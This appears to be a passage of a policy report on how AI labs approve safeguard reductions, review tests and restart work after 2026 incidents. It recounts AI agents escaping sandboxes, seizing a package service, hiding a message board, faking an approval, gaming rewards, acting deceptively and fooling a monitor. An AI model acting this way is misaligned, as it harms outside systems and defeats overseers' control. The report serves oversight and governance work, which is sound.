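| Compensating controls and proof | Verified settings, escape tests and live monitoring; no stated rule that testers must test the monitor |
| Stop conditions | Leaving the scope ends the run and alerts a person |
| Approver, reviewer and dissent | Not mentioned |
| Expiry and restoration | Not mentioned |

The practices give strong guidance on how to run a test but barely address who decides to run it. Anthropic may keep internal approvals that it has not published. If it does not, a tester could follow every published rule and still be unable to show, six months later, who had agreed to remove the classifiers or whether anyone had objected. The practices also have no expiry rule, so a setup that was reasonable for one model could stay in use for the next.

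A laboratory with complete paperwork but no live monitor would probably be less safe than one that followed Anthropic's practices but kept no approvals, because a signed approval cannot interrupt a test run. Paperwork is more useful for preventing a poor decision or for finding the affected tests after something has gone wrong.

### When the record is wrong

Anthropic and Irregular had a written description of their network, but it was false. A longer record could have repeated the error in more detail. It could even have done harm, because an on-call engineer who read that the sandbox was sealed might have mistaken a real connection for part of the simulation, as the models did.

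The record should separate what staff have tested from what they assume. Each line describing the perimeter can give the date and result of its latest test, or be marked "assumed" if it has not been tested. When two organizations share an evaluation, the one that did not build the environment should run the connection test, because the builders are likely to share any misunderstanding that went into it.

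The way a laboratory writes the perimeter also affects how easily staff can check it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, which blocks every destination not listed, and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. Staff can then compare the gateway's log with the record, and any destination that appears only in the log is a discrepancy. This check relies on logged traffic rather than on anyone's belief about the setup, but it would miss traffic that bypassed the gateway.

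Even careful tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to try, so the 25 failed connections in the invented example would prove little about other routes. NIST, NSA and CISA advise laboratories to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A record written on that assumption would specify a second barrier behind each important one and what staff should do if the first fails.

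### Testing the design against the failures of 2026

The full design would probably have stopped the breaches in Anthropic's tests with Irregular. A program that tried to contact an outside address from one of the test machines would have succeeded, exposing the open connection before launch. The machines were in Irregular's environment, so Anthropic's scheduler might not have controlled them. But the evaluations needed Claude, and Anthropic could have withheld access until it received connection test results from the machines Irregular planned to use.

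The UK test is a harder case because the live settings matched what the institute intended, so a program comparing them with the record would have found no difference. AISI wrote that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Requiring a new record for each model would have made someone reconsider that risk for Mythos 5 and explain why agents that needed to download tools should have access to the whole internet.

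The approver might still have said yes, because open internet access and disabled classifiers were common in frontier evaluations at the time and the institute did not expect agents to use the connection against real people. In that case, the compensating controls would have mattered more than the decision to approve. The institute had no dedicated live monitor for the evaluation, and general security monitoring raised the alarm only when data left through the Tor anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. A live monitor with a rule against creating outside accounts or messaging strangers would probably have ended the worst run much earlier.

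OpenAI's breach is the only one that the design would probably not have stopped at the start. A complete record would have listed the package service as reachable, and the live settings would have matched it, because the breach relied on flaws that OpenAI did not know about. An escape test of the kind Anthropic now recommends might have found one of these flaws, but probably not all of them.

A record could still have limited the damage, because a stop condition about unlisted systems would have given the on-call staff a clear reason to end the run on 27 June. A second network barrier that does not depend on the package service is more reliable protection. OpenAI now requires one for high-risk workloads, with separate controls at the sandbox and across the wider cluster, because it assumes that agents may take over any single service.

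## Who can review such a decision independently, and can reviewers keep up?

A reviewer's name on an authorization record does not show whether that person was free to object. In the invented K-7 test, the security engineer came from another department and saw the evidence before the test began, but could not stop the approver from allowing more runs than the engineer wanted. Most real reviewers are also independent in only some respects.

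### Four tests of independence

A reviewer's reporting line matters because someone whose manager is waiting for the results has a reason to approve the test. The reviewer also needs to be able to inspect the live settings and the model's earlier behavior, and to question the people who will run the test. They need the power to stop the test, either because it cannot start without their agreement or because they can end it themselves. The review has to come before the run, because a later review can find a breach or improve the next test but cannot prevent an agent from getting into someone else's computers.

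The table applies these tests to six possible reviewers under typical arrangements, most of which a company could change.

| Possible reviewer | Separate reporting line | Access to information | Power to stop the test | Review before the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer on the team | No | Full | Only if the software requires a second approval | Yes |
| Separate security team | Yes, up to a senior executive | Good, if it can inspect the live system | Yes, if company rules grant it | Yes |
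| Internal safety board | Partly; members may lead affected teams | Mostly what teams submit | Often advisory | For major decisions, seldom for single tests |
| Committee of the company's board | Yes | Mostly what managers submit | Yes, in principle | Rarely, because it meets too seldom |
| Outside evaluator | Yes, but the company controls access | Whatever the contract allows | Usually none | Usually afterwards |
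| Government body | Yes, unless it runs the test itself | Depends on law or agreement | Depends on law | Possible, but slow for routine tests |

A separate security team is the best candidate for reviewing individual decisions, because it can meet all four criteria many times a week. Its independence is weakest at the top, since its head and the head of research usually report to the same chief executive. A company could let the team block a disputed test until an executive overrules the team in writing, and send each override to the board committee, which would then read a few disputes instead of hundreds of requests.

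A second engineer on the same team is still useful for catching a wrong setting, but shares the team's deadline and probably its assumptions.

A reviewer who is independent of the developer may still not be independent of the test. The UK AI Security Institute designed and ran its July test, so it could not also review it independently. OpenAI and Anthropic had some power to stop the test in advance, because they could have refused to supply models with reduced safeguards, but they also had an interest in the results.

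### What the companies' own bodies do

OpenAI has both a board committee and an internal safety board, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from different parts of the company. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that the group assesses what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The leadership therefore makes the decisions.

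The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices at OpenAI, which the nonprofit foundation controls. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release. That power would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI does not say that either body approves the settings of a particular test. Its new network restrictions come closest to requiring such approval. High-risk workloads can no longer have direct or indirect internet access. Other research workloads may fetch live web pages through a controlled service, but "only on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI has not identified who judges each case or whether that person is outside the team making the request.

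OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents the company's processes for assessing and reducing risks in areas such as cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. A company can describe how it handles a whole category of risk without specifying who may turn off a classifier for a particular evaluation.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around periodic Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. Under the 2025 version, a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for approving training and deployment decisions based on assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the unredacted version of the roadmap goes to the board, all full-time employees, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body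 that elects some of the company's directors. Many people close to the work can therefore compare the goals with what they see.

The trust can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web. An audit limited to what the February report covered would have missed the contractor gap.

Google DeepMind's equivalent policy is its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, company councils such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan when a model reached a warning threshold. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. However, a council could still approve a deployment without seeing the settings of a capability test.

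None of these published roles includes approving a particular safeguard reduction before an internal test. The companies may have unpublished rules that require such approval, and these would fit more naturally in a security team's internal procedures than in a public policy. But outsiders cannot currently identify a rule that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would break by letting a test team weaken a classifier on its own authority.

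### METR and Redwood's two reviews at OpenAI

Forlini reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. In their 91-page report, they found that, contrary to a common account, the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to find the answers to the test.

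The review was valuable, but the reviewers could not determine who had let the testing continue, because the period they examined began on the day the evaluations resumed. OpenAI gave them good access to the agents' decisions but excluded most human decisions from the review.

The second review was a pilot of embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a company. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The two could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitor configuration, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to find out how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring.

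They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents act without effective monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report published by CNA.

The pilot passes two of the tests of independence fairly well, because the researchers worked for other organizations and had deep access. But they had no stated power to stop anything, and they examined the monitoring only as it stood through the day they arrived. OpenAI was changing the system while they worked. When METR published its summary on 22 October, the monitoring they had assessed was three months old.

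OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they expected more transparency in future reviews. METR had more freedom in its earlier assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a redacted report without revealing any secrets.

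### From "employee-like access" to the terms of November

On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. By 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked companies to choose evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. The signatories also wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose the terms of their access.

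These conditions deal mainly with money and publication. The safety research organization Apollo Research also warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions about how to develop their models.

OpenAI announced its first four partners on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different assignment:

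| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | Chooses its own priorities within the selected run; OpenAI called the second agreement preliminary |
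| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

None of the assessors' assignments at OpenAI includes deciding whether the company may lower a safeguard for a test. The assignments are described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which reports OpenAI's announcement, and in the assessors' own posts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An assessor might discover that a team had lowered a safeguard badly, but probably only afterwards.

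The four organizations also have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. That rule might well deter employees from reporting that a test had run without permission.

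OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to, but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thought this might be a retreat to a weaker promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which would fit poorly with the signatories' condition about other business.

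Anthropic has published less about its own progress. In its October roadmap update, it named no embedded evaluator but gave itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluation. The proposal is to cover who pays evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. These arrangements are voluntary and separate from any legal duty to have audits.

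### What confidentiality can justify

CNA noted that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take valuable information to rivals. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may work with several competing laboratories in the same year. To address it, OpenAI's pilot required the two researchers to have an escort on site and to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The November program also has rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

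Secrecy also has a safety purpose, because a detailed public list of gaps in a monitoring system could help attackers, or future models that learn from the text. That risk justifies limiting what is published, but not what a reviewer can see. A company could publish the number of requests to reduce safeguards that it received, refused and allowed over a reviewer's objection without describing any weaknesses.

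Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a partial compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

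That last restriction matters most when a company has made a decision informally. If somebody verbally agreed to lower a safeguard, employees' memories may be the only evidence, and the evaluator would need the company's confirmation to publish what they recall. A dated authorization record would let the evaluator establish the approval without relying on memory.

### Four hundred requests a week

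Suppose a laboratory receives 400 requests a week to lower a safeguard, and a proper review takes 45 minutes. The reviews would take 300 hours a week, which is full-time work for 7.5 people. With only three reviewers, the laboratory could either let a queue build up or give each request 18 minutes.

Outside evaluators are currently too small to take over this work. METR and Redwood's pilot took about six weeks of one person's time in total. At 45 minutes per request, that would be enough time to review 320 requests, fewer than come in each week.

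Standing approvals can reduce reviewers' load by covering all later runs of a type of test, as long as those runs stay within set limits. If reviewers receive 400 requests a week and standing approvals cover 90% of them, the remaining 40 take 30 hours to review at 45 minutes each.

That estimate is probably too low, because the 40 remaining requests would be the difficult ones. If each took three hours, they would take 120 hours in total and occupy three people. The original average of 45 minutes would still hold if the 360 routine requests took half an hour each.

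| Arrangement (invented figures) | Individual reviews a week | Time for each | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every request | 400 | 45 minutes | 300 | 7.5 |
| Standing approvals cover 90%; the rest are average | 40 | 45 minutes | 30 | 0.75 |
| Standing approvals cover 90%; the rest are hard | 40 | 3 hours | 120 | 3 |

Three reviewers would be a small expense for a company training frontier models. It may be harder to find people who understand both security and agent behavior, and who would rather review tests than design them.

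People who review safeguard reductions would face pressures similar to those Anthropic has already had in reviewing training environments. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, according to its August post on alignment and security. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

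False alarms make it easy for reviewers to miss real problems. If 95 of every 100 flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 95% of the time and may appear fast and accurate. A laboratory can test for this by adding a few deliberately bad requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. The owners know their environments best, but they also want those environments back in training. So they can supply evidence about a flag, but someone else should decide whether to dismiss it.

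### Which reductions can have standing approval

A standing approval is reasonable when the reviewer can describe the whole test in advance and software can confirm that each run matches the description. For example, a laboratory might let a classifier log one model's exploit-writing without blocking it, as long as the model runs in a sealed sandbox that a program tests before each run. The approval would cap the number of runs and expire after a month.

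Some changes should always have their own review, however often teams ask for them:

| Change | Why it needs its own review |
|---|---|
| Opening a sealed test to the internet | The agent can reach people and systems that nobody listed |
| Turning off logging or live monitoring | Later reviewers lose the evidence they would need |
| Removing two barriers that protect against each other's failure | Each request may look safe when judged alone |
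| First test of a new model with reduced safeguards | Results from earlier models may not apply |
| Extending an exemption to another group of people | The original reason may not cover them |
| Using an outside partner's environment for the first time | Each organization may assume that the other has checked it |
| Continuing or restarting after a warning | The assumptions behind the approval may have failed |

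Even a good standing approval can spread to people it wasn't meant to cover, as Anthropic's exemption for internal work did when it reached about 50,000 contractors. The exemption had no visible count of its users. If every standing approval had listed its expected users and software had counted the actual ones, the gap between an internal team and 50,000 outsiders would have been hard to miss.

The reviewers should also check a random sample of routine requests. Suppose seven of the 360 routine requests in a week fall outside their terms in a way the software cannot recognize, such as a false description of the test's purpose. Checking 18 requests at 20 minutes each would take six hours and have about a 30% chance of finding at least one of these. If the problem continued for four weeks, the chance would rise to roughly 75%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a recurring problem,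 but it is unlikely to stop a single dangerous run, so the changes in the table need individual review.

### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster of January 1986. Seven people died when a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed on an unusually cold morning. Before the accident, engineers had repeatedly found damage to these seals that they had not expected from the design. Each time, they analyzed the damage, decided that enough safety margin remained and accepted it, which widened their idea of what was acceptable for the next decision.

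In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules while their shared idea of an acceptable risk changed a little at a time. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. NASA held formal reviews before every launch, but the senior reviewers relied largely on engineers who had already come to see the damage as acceptable, so a further approval of the same analysis added little protection.

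The 2026 incidents show signs of a similar process, such as the UK institute's outdated judgment about internet access and the unnamed OpenAI employee's remark about patching holes after each escape. This evidence is much thinner than Vaughan's, which came from a large archive of documents and interviews, and one employee's remark does not establish a company's habits. Haste or ignorance could also have led to some of the same decisions.

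Routine approval makes it more likely that safeguards will loosen gradually, because reviewers tend to compare a request with the last one they approved. If each request loosens the previous settings slightly, none of them looks like a large change. Reviewers should therefore see how far the settings have moved from the original baseline and how many times the team has renewed the exception. After a fixed number of renewals, a reviewer who has never approved the exception could examine it as if it were new.

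The fresh reviewer also needs the raw results. If a summary described three earlier escapes as "resolved", the reviewer would receive the team's judgment along with the facts. With the transcripts, the alerts and any recorded dissent, the reviewer could decide whether patching each gap had dealt with the cause.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer could read 400 requests in a day, and companies already use AI for related work. Anthropic runs automated reviews of changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. Such a search could find safeguard reductions made without a request, which a reviewer who reads only requests would miss.

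Anthropic also tried AI review on its August Risk Report. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model first disclosed a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section largely faithful, but criticized one part as too reassuring and objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered important.

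In this review, Mythos 5 could read Slack messages, which none of OpenAI's four outside assessors can do. It also gave its criticisms before publication. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and the reviewer could not delay the report. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report anyway, with the criticisms included.

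A reviewing model from the same family as the one under test may also share its mistakes, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it accepted Mythos 5's false reasoning. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, but the laboratory would have to show confidential test plans to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own computers.

A laboratory could let an AI reviewer reject a request or send it to a person, but not approve the removal of a barrier on its own. Its mistakes would then mostly cause delays, as long as human reviewers did not treat its lack of objection as approval. The reviewer would also need credentials that agents under test cannot access, since an agent in the UK test tried to fake a second person's approval.

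## Who decides whether testing continues or restarts after a warning?

A reviewer can take several days over a request to lower a safeguard because the test is on hold until they answer. But when an alarm goes off during a test, the agents keep working while people decide what to do. OpenAI has not said who decided to let its evaluation continue on 27 June 2026 or to resume testing on 7 July, but it has since changed its rules for both kinds of decision.

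### Why continuing counts as an authorization

If an alert casts doubt on something the approver relied on, such as the network being sealed, whoever lets the test continue is approving a riskier test. An on-call engineer should therefore need the approver's agreement to continue a run after a serious alert, but should be free to stop any run.

The default determines what happens until somebody decides. If agents run until someone proves danger, they keep running while a page goes unanswered or two teams argue, whereas a rule that stops them until someone shows that continuing is safe keeps them idle during those delays. Proving danger can also take a long time. After the June alert, OpenAI's responders needed eight days to find evidence that agents controlled the package service.

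The table compares three defaults at a hypothetical laboratory that gets 40 false alarms a week. Staff clear 30 of them in 15 minutes each and the other 10 in two hours each. They need four hours to confirm a real alarm.

| Default (invented figures) | Running time lost to false alarms each week | Time the agent keeps running after a real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run until staff confirm the danger | None | 4 hours |
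| Pause after 30 minutes unless staff show that the alarm is false | 15 hours | 30 minutes |
| Pause at once and resume when staff show that the alarm is false | 27.5 hours | Seconds |

This laboratory loses 12.5 more hours a week if it pauses at once than if it waits 30 minutes. That loss is small if each alarm stops one evaluation run among thousands, but large if it stops a training run that occupies a whole computing cluster. The laboratory also has to consider what an agent could do in those 30 minutes, which depends on the barriers that remain.

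### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the flag is false.

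Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to show that the agents had not crossed a boundary to let the run continue. Tracing the alert to a hacking test would not have been enough. Responses under the rule should also be much faster than OpenAI's on 19 July, when about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

OpenAI had put only some of its new rules into force by the end of August:

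| Rule | Status in August 2026 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert within 30 minutes | A target for the system in use | The clock starts when monitoring picks up the activity, which may be well after it began |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that a top-priority flag is false | In force | What happens if the three teams disagree |
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force | Less capable models |
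| Isolate research workloads more strongly | Partly in place | Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them |
| Define who may pause work and who may restore it | Planned | The names or roles |
| End an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond | In development | How long the system would wait |

The 30-minute rule depends heavily on the two unfinished rules at the bottom of the table. It requires people to pause the activity, so the agents keep running if everyone is asleep or each team expects another to act.

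OpenAI's products have different defaults for the same kind of warning. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. Tasks run through OpenAI's API stop, since there may be no one to ask. Asking the user is convenient, but a user who wants the task finished has an interest in letting it continue, as does a researcher waiting for test results.

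### The restarts of August

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some needed further changes first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research, which could help produce the evidence for later restarts.

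OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause OpenAI's first in any part of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach.

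The conditions for restarting tests should depend on why they were paused. A laboratory that stops because of one software flaw can reasonably restart after repairing it and looking for similar ones. But if it stops because a model has become more capable, it needs evidence that the safeguards suit the new model, even if it has already repaired earlier flaws.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not identify who approved the restart or publish the criteria the run had to meet.

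OpenAI published some evidence about Astra's behavior. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The tests are relevant because they recreate the kind of situation in which the July agents went out of bounds. But OpenAI ran them itself in a simulation, and the large run was meant to train future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

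In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Good results from one version are therefore weak grounds for letting training continue for weeks without further tests.

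### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training got limited internet access by using a configuration error in the DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was much better than in June and July, although the network barrier had failed again.

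OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and used the time to have teams of agents attack its research environment. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents found new software flaws and misconfigured services. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

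This check was far more demanding than the three connection attempts before the July restart, because the agents looked for their own routes. But OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would notice. OpenAI was accepting some chance of an escape and relying on its staff and software to catch it in time.

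Being able to stop the agents quickly makes that risk easier to accept. In November, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not need to build their own off switches. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For this one kind of alarm, the automatic stop replaces a 30-minute wait.

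OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the latest known arrangements. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and agents continually test the barriers. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because the safety reviews are tied to moving between stages, it is unclear whether they cover a training run that stops and restarts within the research stage.

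### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI had proposed a rule for such restarts during the September pause. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case of the kind Lord Cullen recommended for oil platforms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training.

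A safety case, unlike an authorization record, has to explain why the settings are safe enough. For example, a laboratory might claim that a training run will not harm outside systems because the agents cannot reach the internet, monitors would detect an attempt, and staff could stop it in time. Each of these supporting claims would need its own evidence. An alert about internet access would then undermine a particular claim, so reviewers would know what the laboratory had to show again before a restart.

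According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior people, such as a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case. Any of them could veto the run, so it would stop by default if they disagreed, which was not the case under the August rule. But the proposed reviewers would all be company executives, and some would be reviewing research they lead.

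The senior managers who own a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously before the run starts, but it could discourage them from reporting a problem unless the company judges them on how they handle incidents as well as on how many they have.

The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This covers the case where the engineer is asleep, but someone could acknowledge the alert within a minute and still be investigating it two hours later. The laboratory therefore also needs a deadline for showing that the alert is false.

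OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behavior. thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

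### Anthropic's freeze in April

Anthropic stopped part of its work for safety reasons before any of the summer's breaches became public. In April 2026, as flawed training environments accumulated, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Anthropic had also found that some runs accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking.

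The freeze applied to changes to the environments, and Anthropic does not say that it stopped training. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired their own work. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired one had to be recertified before it could enter another training run. The company therefore had to make many small restart decisions, all under a common specification.

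Letting a team restart its working environments while the broken ones wait avoids the pressure that builds around one large restart. But it also makes mistakes harder to see, such as when Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to study the effects of flawed environments. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Wrongly dismissing a warning about a flawed environment may therefore cause harm long after the training run ends.

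Anthropic paused work again after the July incidents. It stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a new classifier for them. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed an updated classifier. Stating what each group needed made it harder to restart them just because time had passed.

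### What the US agencies want checked

One of the ten practices in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers recovery. Under it, laboratories should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The table compares the steps, as summarized by National Law Review, with events from 2026.

| Recovery step | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified copies of the model, its agent software, the sandbox and the tool settings | In June, agents created accounts for themselves on OpenAI's package service, so restarting the old service could have preserved their access |
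| Patch or report the flaws that the agent used | OpenAI reported the July flaw to the package service's maker |
| Test the monitors, logs, network allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms | OpenAI's agents attacked its containment before the October restart |
| Check that the new controls would have caught the incident | OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors |
| Record the recovery decision and the risk that remains | OpenAI's account of the 28 August restart names no approver |
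| Avoid reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect | Anthropic undid three days of training in February |

In OpenAI's replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. A replay is a good test of detection but a weaker test of a new barrier, because recorded agents cannot respond to the barrier by trying another route. To test whether agents would get around it, a laboratory needs live ones, preferably somewhere an escape could do no harm.

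The last step in the table applies to incidents during training. If a model earned rewards for getting around a barrier, repairing the barrier and continuing from the same point would not remove what it had learned. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping track of when a model generates training data for other models or grades their work, so staff can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

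The agencies also want laboratories to resume testing only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. "Satisfied" is a vague standard, and leaders can be satisfied because nobody has told them about the most serious problems. In July, for example, OpenAI's leaders for incident response did not know about the agents' message board. The requirement to record the remaining risk helps because leaders who have to write down what could still go wrong have a reason to ask about it. The guidance is voluntary, so a laboratory can restart testing without doing any of this.

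### Emergency changes and late approvals

Responders sometimes have to change a system before anyone can review the change. A rule could let anyone on call strengthen a safeguard immediately and explain it afterwards, but require approval before weakening one. If the monitor in the invented K-7 test crashed at two in the morning, the engineer on duty could stop the runs without asking but could not continue them while the monitor was down, even if the team would lose a night's work.

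Tightening a barrier can also have side effects. For example, OpenAI's July rebuild accidentally cleared the agents' message board. Responders should therefore copy a system's storage before any emergency repair, as OpenAI did.

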